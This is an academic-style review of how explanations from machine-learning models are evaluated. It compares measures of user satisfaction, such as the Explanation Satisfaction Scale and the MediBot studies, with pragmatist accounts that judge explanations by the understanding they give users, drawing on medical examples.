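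The model rates a patient as high-risk if NT-proBNP is above 2,000 and either haemoglobin is below 11 or potassium is above 5.5. It rates everyone else as low-risk. Anna's NT-proBNP is 2,600, her haemoglobin is 10.5 and her potassium is 4.2, so the model rates her as high-risk. The explanation a cardiologist sees can be either the rule itself or a bar chart for Anna, with a long bar for NT-proBNP and a short one for haemoglobin.

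In **binary forced choice**, the participant sees both explanations and picks the one of higher quality. Our cardiologist picks the chart because she can take it in at a glance. The researchers record her choice but have no correct answer to check it against.

**Forward simulation.** The participant receives an explanation and an input, and predicts the model's output. Ben, the new patient, also has an NT-proBNP of 2,600, but his haemoglobin is 13 and his potassium is 4.2. With the rule, the cardiologist can work out that the model will rate him low-risk, because neither of the other two conditions holds. With only Anna's chart, she will probably guess high-risk, because NT-proBNP had the longest bar. The correct answer is whatever the model outputs, so "low-risk" is correct even if Ben's heart fails the next day.

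In **counterfactual simulation**, the participant receives an explanation, an input and an output, and says what would have to change for the model to give a different output. For Anna, the model would switch to low-risk if her haemoglobin were 11 or more, or if her NT-proBNP were 2,000 or less. The cardiologist can read both answers off the rule. From the chart, she might guess that a lower NT-proBNP would change the output, but she couldn't tell how much lower it would have to be, and she could overlook haemoglobin because its bar is short.

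So the cardiologist prefers the chart but does better with the rule. The comparison slightly favors the rule, because the chart describes one patient and was no guide to Ben. Still, the example shows that the tasks can give conflicting results, and Doshi-Velez and Kim don't say which result should count when that happens.

The two simulation tasks have their own weakness, because people find it easier to predict a model's decisions when the model agrees with their expectations (*On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, 2021). A cardiologist who already believes that high NT-proBNP means danger will predict many outputs correctly without looking at the explanation. To tell whether the explanation helped, researchers need to know how well she would have done without it, preferably on cases like Ben's, where the model does something she doesn't expect.

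### A table of tasks and methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim also propose a way to discover what makes explanations work. They imagine a large table with a row for each real-world task and a column for each explanation method. Each cell records how well people performed that task with that method. One cell might show how much a decision tree with fewer than four levels helped doctors identify pneumonia in American patients under 30.

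Researchers could then apply matrix factorisation, a technique that online shops use to recommend products. It gives each row and column a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying the lists together approximately reproduces the table. The numbers represent hidden dimensions that the tasks and methods share.

Suppose the technique finds two dimensions. A bedside alarm gets the numbers 0.9 and 0.1, and a research project on the causes of a disease gets 0.2 and 0.8. Among the methods, a short rule gets 0.9 and 0.2, and a full list of rules gets 0.1 and 0.9. The short rule's score on the bedside alarm is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. The remaining scores follow in the same way:

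| | Short rule | Full list of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside alarm | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| Research project | 0.34 | 0.74 |

Researchers can use these numbers to predict scores for cells that nobody has tested. Suppose an annotated chart scored 0.60 on both of these tasks, which implies that both its numbers are 0.6. Researchers then study a new task, emergency triage, and find that the short rule scores 0.78 and the full list 0.35. Triage must therefore have the numbers 0.8 and 0.3, so the annotated chart, which has not been tested on triage, should score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.66 on it.

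The technique would not reveal what the dimensions mean, so researchers would have to guess and then test their guesses. In this example, the first dimension looks like brevity and the second like detail. Doshi-Velez and Kim offer some guesses in advance. Tasks may differ in whether the user needs to understand one decision or the whole model, how much time and expertise the user has, and what the formal problem leaves out. Methods may differ in what basic units, or "cognitive chunks", their explanations use, how many there are and how they fit together. Researchers could test these guesses in cheap human-grounded experiments.

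Filling in the table would take a lot of work, because every cell needs an evaluation in a real application, and ten tasks with ten methods would need a hundred. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose shared collections of problems, ideally with experts who have agreed to evaluate methods on them. Herman (2017) warns in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* that an unbalanced selection of tasks and methods would bias the dimensions.

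There is a little evidence that different tasks need different explanations. Lage, in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, describes an algorithm that uses people's responses as it searches for an interpretable model. Those responses tended to favour different formal properties on different datasets. These were only trends, but they suggest that no single property will stand in for interpretability everywhere.

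### Does the scheme formalise the satisfaction account?

On the satisfaction account, we find the better explanation by learning which one satisfies users more, and binary forced choice comes close to this. Other passages also fit the account. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition makes interpretability depend on a human audience, and they call human beings "the correct test set" for judgements about it. They also expect that experts may prefer a larger model that confirms what they know to a smaller and more opaque one. The tutorial's questions for application-based evaluation include whether scientists find the explanations useful, which researchers would presumably learn by asking them.

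Someone who knows the scheme only from secondary sources could easily conclude that it is about preference. *Explainable AI*, a review of interpretability methods, illustrates human-grounded evaluation with a version of forced choice in which people choose the interpretation they believe best captures the essence of an input.

Forced choice is one of three tasks in the paper, and Doshi-Velez and Kim describe it as a basic test of face validity "made quantitative". It does not quite test satisfaction, because participants choose the explanation of higher quality. A cardiologist could pick an explanation she finds tedious because she thinks it is more precise.

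The two simulation tasks measure performance against correct answers that depend on the model, so a participant can be delighted with an explanation and still fail both. Application-grounded tests measure results on the real task, such as whether people find more errors or discriminate less, and the cells of the proposed table would hold the same kind of results. Doshi-Velez and Kim never mention users' satisfaction with explanations.

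The argument from incompleteness is also hard to reconcile with the satisfaction reading. Kim and Doshi-Velez illustrate it in the tutorial with a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The model learned that asthma *lowers* the risk, because doctors had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, so more of them survived. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent those patients home. An explanation that showed the asthma rule would be valuable because it would alarm a doctor, while one that left asthma out might seem more sensible and please the doctor more without removing the danger.

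The alarming explanation was good because it exposed a fault. A defender of the satisfaction account could reply that the doctor would be satisfied with it once she understood what it had revealed. But even if she would, her satisfaction would depend on the explanation having exposed the fault.

Merry and colleagues read the paper to mean that a model is interpretable if it helps people do a task better. This reading is much closer to the text than the satisfaction reading, although it leaves out forced choice.

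The paper's first version, *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability* (2017), doesn't support the satisfaction reading either. It has the same definition, argument from incompleteness and three tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim later changed the title and added a diagram of the three kinds of evaluation.

The paper therefore gives no support to the constitutive claim that satisfying users is what makes an explanation good. It gives limited support to the measurement claim, since forced choice uses people's judgements as some evidence of quality. The practical claim, that designers should satisfy users so that they adopt the software, hardly appears. Doshi-Velez and Kim list trust, alongside fairness and privacy, among the qualities that explanations can help people to check, and they don't suggest designing explanations to increase it.

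Doshi-Velez and Kim never rank the three tasks, so their scheme allows the satisfaction reading. A researcher who runs only a forced choice can correctly call it a human-grounded evaluation in their sense. But under their rule that claims should match evaluations, the researcher may conclude only that participants judged one explanation to be better.

### Experiments on length and complexity

Doshi-Velez and Kim soon helped run human-grounded experiments. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues studied which kinds of complexity make a set of rules hard to use. They published a shorter account later that year as a conference paper, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*.

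The rules were about aliens. In one version of the study, participants learned that a machine-learning system had worked out what each alien liked to eat, and in another, which medicines each alien needed. A typical rule was that an alien who is calm, or who is nodding while it is sunny, wants either spices or vegetables and grains. Participants had no prior beliefs about what aliens eat, so they had to rely on the rules. They could not predict the model correctly just because its outputs matched what they already believed.

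Lage and colleagues based their tasks on Doshi-Velez and Kim's suggestions but left out forced choice. Participants chose a meal or medicine that fitted the rules, checked whether a given one fitted, or decided whether the verdict would change if one fact about the alien changed. After each answer, they rated how hard the explanation was to use, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). The study measured preference through this rating, alongside speed and accuracy, instead of through a separate task.

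The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They analysed the results of only 367, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. The table gives the average effect of each change to the rules, first for the medical version and then for the food version. The times are for correct answers only.

| Change to the rules | Extra seconds per answer | Change in difficulty rating |
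|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 / 1.0 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| One more item in each line's conclusion | 2.4 / 1.6 | 0.12 / 0.12 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 / 5.9 | 0.18 / 0.25 |
| Concepts written out in the rules instead of defined separately by name | −13.0 / −7.9 | −0.23 / −0.12 |
| One more repetition of the relevant facts | 1.9 / 0.9 | 0.06 / 0.07 |

New concepts slowed people down most. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. Repetition had no statistically significant effect on speed. The researchers had expected that naming a concept once and reusing the name would help, as it does in ordinary writing, but participants were faster when the rules spelled the concept out each time. (Lage and colleagues write that the effects of length on speed were significant only in the food version. Their own statistics show the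 reverse: the effects pass their threshold only in the medical version.)

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, and Lage and colleagues think they coped with harder rules by taking longer. An earlier report on similar experiments, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), likewise found that complexity made people slower and less satisfied but had much less effect on accuracy.

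The difficulty ratings largely followed the response times. This gives some support to the measurement claim, and Lage and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes use people's ratings in place of more demanding tests. However, the ratings tracked ease of use. The longer report labels them "subjective satisfaction", while the conference paper calls them "subjective difficulty of use". The second label is better, because a person can find an explanation easy to use and still think it inadequate, and questionnaires designed to measure satisfaction cover more than ease.

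Lage and colleagues also warn that the participants had a financial reason to dislike slow explanations. Each received a fixed $3 for the session, so anyone who finished faster earned more per hour. The researchers left for later work the question of whether people would give the same ratings without that incentive.

The study also could not test whether people's ratings respond to fidelity, because no participant saw an explanation that misdescribed the system. The researchers wrote the rules by hand and presented them as the system's actual reasoning, and the correct answers followed from those rules.

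## How explanation satisfaction is measured and predicted

Lage and colleagues measured difficulty with a single question about ease of use. Robert Hoffman and three colleagues tried to measure satisfaction itself in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, which they wrote for the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Their Explanation Satisfaction Scale is part of a larger scheme that also covers what users know and how well they perform.

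### Why goodness and satisfaction have different judges

Hoffman and colleagues hold that what counts as an explanation depends on what the user needs, already knows and is trying to do. A cardiologist who wants to know how a piece of heart-failure software works needs a different answer from one who wants to know what to do when it is wrong, and an outside judge can't tell which answer a particular cardiologist needs.

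Hoffman and colleagues measure an explanation's goodness separately from users' satisfaction with it. Researchers who did not create the system assess goodness with a checklist of seven yes-or-no statements, while users rate their satisfaction with the explanation after working with the system. The two measures differ mainly in who answers and when, since their statements are nearly the same. The goodness checklist even includes a statement that the explanation is satisfying.

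*Position* (2020) argues that satisfaction methods work for one or a few explanations, but that researchers who need to assess many will have to develop goodness methods further. XAITK's *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, a page from an online toolkit, says the checklist still lacks data on its reliability.

That page also says that a good explanation is accurate about the thing it explains, but neither list has a statement about this. Both have a statement on whether the explanation shows how accurate the *software* is, so an explanation that misdescribes a model could get the highest score from both users and independent judges.

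### Scoring two respondents

The satisfaction scale has eight statements, which users rate from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"). The table shortens the statements and shows invented answers from two cardiologists who have used the prototype's SHAP bar chart.

| Statement | Dr Keller | Dr Vogt |
|---|---|---|
| From the explanation, I understand how the software works | 4 | 3 |
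| The explanation is satisfying | 5 | 2 |
| It has enough detail | 4 | 2 |
| It seems complete | 3 | 3 |
| It tells me how to use the software | 4 | 4 |
| It is useful to my goals | 5 | 5 |
| It shows me how accurate the software is | 2 | 5 |
| It lets me judge when to trust the software and when not to | 2 | 5 |
| **Total (from 8 to 40)** | **29** | **29** |

Both doctors give the chart 29 points, an average of about 3.6 per statement, but they disagree about it. Keller likes the chart and realises that it doesn't show how accurate the software is. Vogt finds it thin and unsatisfying but wrongly thinks it shows the software's accuracy. Vogt's answer on this point adds three more points to the chart's score than Keller's correct one.

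A researcher who reports only the total would miss all of this. Researchers also adapt the wording of the statements to their own systems. For example, the statements in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) refer to "the trained model".

### Validating the scale

Hoffman and colleagues began with nine statements and asked 35 attendees at a DARPA-sponsored meeting to mark each as essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Most attendees were researchers, and only three were psychologists. Hoffman and colleagues then converted the share who chose "essential" or "useful" into a score from −1 to +1, where 0 means that half chose one of those options. The average score was 0.60 among computer scientists (about 80%) and 0.43 among people with doctorates (about 72%). Hoffman and colleagues considered this reasonably high agreement, although they cite a recommended minimum of 0.50.

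They dropped the statement that the explanation "contains irrelevant details" because many attendees found it confusing. It was the only statement on which agreement would have lowered the score, so someone who ticks "I agree strongly" for every remaining statement without reading them gets the maximum score of 40.

A second check was whether answers to the different statements rise and fall together. The usual statistic for this is Cronbach's alpha, where *k* is the number of statements:

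α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the statements / variance of the total)

If the answers were unrelated, the variance of the total would equal the sum of the separate variances, and alpha would be 0. Alpha approaches 1 as the answers become more strongly correlated. Hoffman and colleagues report 0.86, though they don't make clear whose answers they used. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reported an adequate 0.746 for the eight statements.

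The third check was whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Experts wrote good explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones find directions. The researchers wrote bad versions, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. According to one bad version, computers predict a hurricane's path by looking up the path that earlier hurricanes from the same place took most often. Eight students and junior researchers gave the good versions an average score of 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00.

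That is a large difference, but with eight people it fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Because the bad versions had several faults at once, we also can't tell from the test whether the volunteers noticed the errors or only the poor writing. Two of the printed figures need correcting. The reported average above 40 is impossible on the eight-statement scale, so the volunteers may have used all nine statements. The F statistic of .455 doesn't match the reported p-value of under .08, though 4.55 would.

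### What else the scheme measures

*Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) lists six things to assess: goodness, satisfaction, the user's mental model of the system (their understanding of how it works), curiosity, trust, and the joint performance of the person and the software. Researchers can study the mental model by having users predict the system's outputs or draw a diagram of how it works. The earlier report recommends using more than one such method and warns that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems.

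Curiosity is on the list because an explanation can suppress it, for instance by giving users too much detail, and leave a flawed mental model in place. Hoffman and colleagues want users to trust the system where it is dependable and distrust it where it isn't. They recommend measuring trust repeatedly, since one surprising error can destroy it.

These measures fit into a hypothesis that good, satisfying explanations help users build a good mental model, which in turn leads to appropriate trust and better performance. Satisfaction comes early in this sequence, and experiments are needed to test whether it leads to the later steps. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes models of the process that put understanding before satisfaction. In either case, a researcher who measures only satisfaction assumes it is connected to understanding without testing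 the connection.

As part of the scheme, Hoffman and colleagues also suggest that perhaps the most powerful test of a system's performance is how easily its prospective users can be persuaded to adopt it. They add that many users may be content with shallow explanations.

### What predicts satisfaction with counterfactuals

A satisfaction score doesn't show what users liked about an explanation. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues examined which qualities predict satisfaction. They used a dataset in which 206 people each rated 30 counterfactual explanations, and kept 196 people after excluding those who failed checks on attention and response quality. One explanation concerned a divorced 31-year-old woman with a high-school education who works 20 hours a week and earns less than average. According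 to the explanation, she would need a bachelor's degree to earn more than average.

Participants rated their overall satisfaction and six qualities from 1 to 6. They rated a seventh quality, complexity, from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex), with 0 as the ideal. Domnich and colleagues fitted a linear equation that predicts satisfaction from the seven qualities. Each coefficient is the predicted change in satisfaction when that quality's rating rises by one point and the others stay the same.

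| Quality | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Trust: the change would bring about the outcome | 0.362 |
| Feasibility: the change is realistic | 0.358 |
| Completeness | 0.170 |
| Complexity | 0.080 |
| Consistency | 0.067 |
| Fairness | 0.017 |
| Understandability: the phrasing is clear | −0.069 |

The equation's constant term is 0.177. Suppose someone rates the explanation about the bachelor's degree 5 for trust, feasibility and consistency, 4 for completeness and fairness, 6 for understandability and 0 for complexity. The predicted satisfaction is about 4.4. If the same person considers how hard it would be for the woman to study and lowers the feasibility rating to 2, the prediction falls to about 3.4.

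The seven ratings accounted for about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Without trust and feasibility, the other five accounted for 58%. The equation did nearly as well, at about 72%, on explanations that weren't used to fit it.

Domnich and colleagues think trust and feasibility matter most because people want changes they can make and believe will work. This makes sense for counterfactuals, which readers easily take as advice. But both ratings concern the suggested change and its effects in the world. A reader can give both ratings without knowing whether the change would alter the model's output, which is what a counterfactual explanation is supposed to report.

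The coefficients also don't show that making an explanation more feasible would raise satisfaction by the predicted amount. The same people gave all the ratings, and their ratings of five of the qualities tended to rise and fall together. Domnich and colleagues suspect that participants formed one general impression of each explanation. Someone who already liked an explanation may have rated it as more feasible for that reason. The overlap among the ratings may also explain the negative coefficient for understandability, since clear phrasing is unlikely to displease people.

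Complexity had little effect in the linear equation, and Domnich and colleagues conclude that more detail need not reduce satisfaction. The complexity scale makes this hard to establish, because satisfied participants clustered near the ideal of 0 and dissatisfied ones were more common at both ends. A linear equation misses most of this pattern because the drops in satisfaction on either side of 0 cancel out. However, a random forest, which can fit a curve, predicted satisfaction no better, so the effect of complexity was probably modest. The raters also only had to read the explanations. Complexity is more of a burden when people have to work through rules to answer questions, as Lage and colleagues' participants did.

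### Satisfaction during a wrong diagnosis

Alam and Mueller (2021), in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, tracked ratings over time, whereas Domnich and colleagues' participants rated finished explanations. Eighty psychology students played patients with stomach pain who consulted a simulated system, MediBot, over six imaginary weeks separated by crosswords. MediBot first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely cause. The patients got worse, and MediBot eventually changed its diagnosis to coeliac disease, which was correct.

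One group received no explanations. Another began with a tutorial on how MediBot works, including a warning that it tries the most likely diagnosis first and can therefore be wrong. A third received a weekly chart of each disease's probability, with a written reason for the latest decision. Every week the students rated their satisfaction and trust, along with the accuracy, sufficiency, usefulness and completeness of what they had been told.

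The weekly explanations helped most when the diagnosis was changing, and they largely prevented the fall in ratings that the other groups showed. The tutorial did not raise satisfaction, even though it had predicted this very situation. At the end, however, students who had seen the tutorial agreed more than the group without explanations that they understood MediBot's method and why it had changed its mind. So did the students with weekly explanations. (The article's text says that the tutorial group did better than the weekly group on two statements, but its table shows no significant difference between them.)

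The tutorial result fits poorly with Hoffman and colleagues' definition of satisfaction as the feeling of understanding, because people felt that they understood more but were not more satisfied. Alam and Mueller suggest that the weekly ratings reflected the immediate situation. A patient who is still ill may understand why the software was wrong but remain unhappy with it.

Their second experiment, with 113 students, compared written reasons alone, written reasons with charts, written reasons with examples of past patients, and no explanation. In the middle two weeks, students were more satisfied with charts or examples than with written reasons alone, which were no more satisfying than no explanation. By the last two weeks, MediBot had found the right diagnosis, and the groups, including the one given no explanation, were about equally satisfied.

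A researcher who had given the questionnaire only at the end would have concluded that the explanations made no difference. The ratings seem to partly reflect how well things were going for the patient. The students were not ill, so real patients might react more strongly or care more about the reasons.

### How often researchers ask about satisfaction

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 user studies. Only 11 measured satisfaction, compared with 33 for understanding and about 30 for trust. The count for satisfaction depends on its definition, though it suggests that medical researchers seldom study it. The reviewers classified each question by its content and defined satisfaction narrowly, as the fulfilment a user gets from interacting with the system. Of the studies that measured understanding,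 17 relied only on users' own reports of it, which Hoffman and colleagues would call very close to satisfaction.

Reviews with broader definitions find more studies that measure satisfaction. Shymanski and colleagues quote one which found that a large portion of the literature evaluates user satisfaction through questionnaires and interviews. Even studies that use the word "satisfaction" may measure different things. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found questions about satisfaction with the explanation as a whole, its style, the type of chart and the information provided. Most of the healthcare studies wrote their own questionnaires and almost none reused earlier questions, so scores can't easily be compared across studies.

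### The case for asking users

The best reason to ask users to rate explanations is that they know what they wanted to find out. An independent judge using the goodness checklist may approve of a precise account of how the random forest works, when the cardiologist wanted to know whether a recent transfusion could have distorted the result. Her low rating would reveal a failure that the judge missed. Ratings also give each explanation its own score, whereas asking people to choose between two explanations shows only which one they prefer, even if both are poor.

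Ratings are cheap as well. Eight answers take a few minutes, while a study in which users think aloud produces recordings that someone must transcribe and analyse. This matters in medicine, where participants are hard to recruit. About half of the purely quantitative studies in Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' review had 16 participants or fewer. (Samples that small also make average ratings unreliable, and the reviewers recommend thorough interviews instead.)

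Finally, dissatisfaction often points to a real defect, as it did with the impossible sodium value. In Domnich and colleagues' data, every explanation that people rated as unfair also had low satisfaction ratings, and MediBot's ratings fell when it changed its diagnosis without giving a reason. Complaints like these usually come from users who have noticed something, so they are better evidence than praise, which users may give because they couldn't see what was wrong.

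### What a valid questionnaire establishes

Validating a questionnaire means showing that it measures what it is meant to measure. Hoffman and colleagues offer some evidence that their statements are relevant to satisfaction, that answers to different statements correlate, and that scores are higher for explanations written to be good. If larger studies confirmed these findings, we could be confident that users who give high scores are satisfied.

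Even an accurate measure of satisfaction would not tell us whether satisfied users understand the system. A questionnaire could measure very well how rested people feel and still be a poor guide to how long they slept. Researchers would have to compare the answers with recorded hours before using it to measure sleep. The measurement claim about explanations needs the same kind of comparison, and there is reason to doubt it, since users in Shymanski and colleagues' study were satisfied even with placebic explanations. A validation study could not establish the constitutive claim either, because measuring satisfaction accurately doesn't show that satisfaction is what makes an explanation good.

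Baer and colleagues compared ratings with understanding in 200 people, who learned to predict how a simulated AI would sort line graphs into two classes. Highlighting on each graph was supposed to show which part the AI had used. It always matched that part completely for some participants, but overlapped with it by 85%, 70% or 55% for others. In an exploratory analysis, people's own ratings were correlated with how well they predicted the AI only when the highlighting was fully correct. If this holds more widely, ratings can stand in for a test of understanding only where researchers already know that the explanations are accurate, which they can't learn from users.

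## The view that explanations should give understanding for a purpose

Researchers who doubt that ratings show whether users understand a system can test users' understanding directly. Some philosophers go further and hold that providing understanding is what makes an explanation good. Like defenders of the satisfaction account, they think an explanation is always for someone, so the same chart can be good for a cardiologist and useless for her patient. But they think whether the chart is good for the cardiologist depends on what it enables her to work out, not on her opinion of it.

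### Explanatory pragmatism

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, develop this view for medical AI. They start from cases like a doctor explaining to a patient how a vaccine works. On their account, an explanation is an act of conveying information so that an audience will understand something. It is good to the extent that it would produce this understanding in people who paid attention and made an effort. People can also use explanations to manipulate others into trusting them. Nyrup and Robinson compare this to lying, which depends on the general assumption that assertions aim at the truth.

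Nyrup and Robinson think understanding is closely tied to the ability to draw inferences. Someone could learn from a textbook that a computer's hard disk stores its programs and that overheating breaks components. If they couldn't use these facts to work out why their computer had stopped, we would hesitate to say that they understood computers. Which inferences matter depends on the purpose. In one of their examples, Mo understands his fridge well enough to keep food fresh, but when it breaks he says he doesn't understand it, because he now needs to repair it.

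These two ideas give a definition of explainability. In a context *C*, an explainer *S* can explain *P* to an audience *A* to the extent that *S* can give *A* the information *A* needs to draw the inferences about *P* that the purposes at issue in *C* require.

- ***P*** is the thing to explain, such as a single prediction or a whole model.
- ***S*** is the explainer, who may be a person using a tool such as SHAP. An automatic explanation generator can also fill this role.
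- ***A*** is the audience. What its members already know affects what they need to hear.
- ***C*** is the conversation in which someone claims that *P* is or isn't explainable. It determines the purposes.

The context that sets the purpose need not be the audience's own. If two hospital managers discuss whether nurses can understand an alert well enough to act on it, the purpose is acting on the alert, even if the nurses have no interest in understanding it. Some other accounts start from what the audience wants. One that Nyrup and Robinson discuss requires a system to satisfy the user's "subjective epistemic longing". Under their own account, people can argue about what the audience *should* be able to do.

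Even a simple system can fall short of this standard. Suppose a program's only rule is to predict more congestion at a road junction when there is more activity in a certain group of camera pixels. If the pixels are scattered across several cameras, the rule means nothing to a traffic planner. If they show a turn-off that leads to the junction, she can infer that roadworks on that route might make the program unreliable. If they show a car park across the city, she knows what the program responds to but not why this predicts congestion. She may need to learn more about the city's traffic before the rule is useful to her.

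### A model that predicts recovery of consciousness

Nyrup and Robinson apply their definition to a model from *Prognostication of chronic disorders of consciousness using brain functional networks* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2018). The model is for patients who remain unconscious or minimally conscious at least a month after a brain injury. It uses a brain scan, the patient's age, the cause of the injury and the time since it happened to predict the patient's later score on a responsiveness scale from 0 to 23, and whether the patient will recover consciousness. The yes-or-no prediction was correct about 88% of the time in three groups of patients from Beijing and Guangzhou. A prediction of no recovery could lead doctors and relatives to end life support.

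Song and colleagues call the model interpretable because it is a weighted sum of only nine inputs, which neuroscientists would recognise, and because earlier studies had connected some of the brain regions involved to consciousness. Nyrup and Robinson agree that this makes the model highly explainable to scientists who want to compare it with other research, but physicians have different purposes.

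One physician might have to decide whether to use the model, without further testing, in a hospital with a different mix of patients, so she needs to infer whether it will be as accurate there. Some of its most important inputs come from the default mode network, a group of brain regions active when the mind is at rest. Studies have linked activity in this network to childhood poverty, depression, antidepressants and experience of meditation. Any of these might be more common among the new patients, and neuroscientists don't know enough to say whether that would invalidate the predictions. The physician could therefore memorise the whole formula and still be unable to infer how accurate the model will be. She also has a simpler reason for caution, because Song and colleagues' Guangzhou group included no stroke patients, so nobody had tested the model on stroke patients outside Beijing.

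A physician treating a particular patient has to combine the prediction with other evidence. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a blood test for an enzyme that is associated with recovery. To add invented numbers, suppose that 25% of similar patients recover, and that a favourable prediction is four times as likely for patients who will recover as for those who won't. A favourable prediction then raises the chance of recovery to 57%. Suppose also that a positive blood test is three times as likely for patients who will recover. If the enzyme is unrelated to the brain activity in the scan, a positive test raises the chance to 80%. If the enzyme is just a by-product of that activity, the chance stays at 57%. The physician therefore needs to know how the two pieces of evidence are related, which she couldn't learn from a list of the model's nine inputs. Nyrup and Robinson think she also needs practical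 experience with the model.

They say little about families, but their questions apply to families too. Relatives deciding about life support need to infer what the prediction means for the patient's future and how likely it is to be wrong. They don't need to know anything about brain networks to do this, but they do need to know what counts as recovery. Song and colleagues counted patients as recovered if they could at least follow commands. Of the 112 patients in the three groups, 31 reached this level, and 20 of those 31 could not live independently. None could return to work or school. If a family hears that a patient will recover and pictures life as it was before, they have drawn a false inference, even if the prediction is correct.

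The 88% figure could also mislead them. Because 81 of the 112 patients did not recover, a program that predicted "no recovery" for everyone would have been right 72% of the time. A family facing an unfavourable prediction needs to know how often patients with such predictions recover.

Developers need to be able to infer where the model will fail and what to change. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, review more than 100 publications on what different groups want from explainable systems, and single out verification, checking that a system works as intended, as especially important to developers. In this case, a developer has to worry about head movement, because patients with these conditions can't keep still on request and movement during a scan can distort the measured connections between brain regions. Song and colleagues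 discarded the parts of each scan with the most movement. If an unusually strong connection drives a prediction, a developer should be able to work out whether it reflects the patient's brain or movement that remained in the data. To do that, the developer needs details of the scan and its processing that would not help the family.

### Testing what people can do

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Andrés Páez reaches a similar view from the philosophy of science. Páez argues that researchers can't explain opaque models in the fully true way that philosophers have traditionally required, and should instead aim for objective understanding by any means that provides it. A subway map, for example, gets the distances between stations wrong but helps passengers understand the network. Páez rejects a "purely subjective sense of explanation" and warns that methods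 which only relate inputs to outputs are more likely to follow users' preferences and oversimplify.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez treats understanding as a success concept, meaning that people have it only if they can successfully use what they know. People might show that they understand a system by saying what it would have done with a different input, by repairing it, or by gaming it. Researchers can therefore observe understanding. In one experiment that Páez describes, participants had to predict a system's advice in new situations, and those who had seen counterfactual explanations did no better than those who had seen no explanation.

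Fleisher's definition of explainability is narrower than Nyrup and Robinson's, because it covers only models that come with a post hoc method. It requires that people be in a position to understand the decision, so a model can be explainable to a cardiologist who never opens its bar chart. To understand the decision, it is enough that she accepts an explanation and can use its information about causal patterns, meaning how a change in one thing changes another. A feeling of insight is not enough. (Fleisher allows the explanation to simplify what the model does.)

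*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) turns the general idea into a list of six kinds of ability. Its example is a program that ranks job applicants, including one called April. The table lists the abilities roughly from least to most demanding.

| Ability | Example | How researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | A manager sees that the program has ranked April tenth | Most studies take it for granted |
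| Assessing | April judges whether her rejection was appropriate | Choosing between equally accurate models that use different strategies |
| Predicting | A careers consultant foresees that April will rank well | Working out a model's output for a new input |
| Intervening | April changes her application to improve her rank | Saying which values must change to alter the output |
| Explaining | The manager tells April why the program rejected her | Finding the source of a model's errors |
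| Designing | A developer specifies a fair and accurate system from scratch | No known test with users |

Speith and colleagues do not think explanations should always aim to give people the most demanding ability. April may only need to assess one decision, while an auditor has to predict whether the program will remain fair.

One weakness of this approach is that people can repeat an explanation they don't understand, or guess an output correctly. Speith and colleagues therefore recommend asking them to rephrase the explanation and make predictions about a range of cases. Another weakness is that someone might understand a system but lack the words to explain it. Speith and colleagues accept that their list may not capture everything about understanding, because they want a standard researchers can use. They rule out users' reports of their own understanding because such reports can't distinguish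 a sense of understanding from the real ability.

The accounts also disagree about how much a person has to know. Speith and colleagues count reliable prediction as a form of understanding even when it comes only from watching inputs and outputs. Páez thinks people who have only tinkered with the inputs are generalising from a few observations, and that real understanding requires some grasp of how the model's parts fit together. On Nyrup and Robinson's account, the answer can depend on the purpose. A consultant who only wants to know where April should apply may need nothing beyond good predictions, but the physician considering the model for a new hospital needs to know why those predictions have been right.

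### Where the verdicts differ

Suppose a hospital gives a patient's son a coloured picture of his father's brain and a friendly paragraph saying that the model found encouraging activity. The son gives this explanation top marks on all eight statements of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, but he can't say what recovery would involve, how often the model is wrong or what might have changed the prediction. On the satisfaction account, the explanation is about as good for him as it could be, whereas on Nyrup and Robinson's view it fails if its purpose is to help him decide about treatment.

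Now suppose the physician at the new hospital receives a dry report on which patients took part in the study and how the researchers tested the model. She had hoped to learn how the brain produces consciousness, and she gives the report 2 on every statement, for a total of 16. Yet she correctly infers from it that her hospital should test the model before relying on it, especially for stroke patients. The report is a good explanation for the purpose of that decision, even though it counts as a poor one under the satisfaction account.

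A defender of the account could reply that the physician is only disappointed and may still have the feeling of understanding that Hoffman and colleagues call satisfaction. But the example would also count against the account if she doubted that she had understood the report, because she could still answer every question about it correctly.

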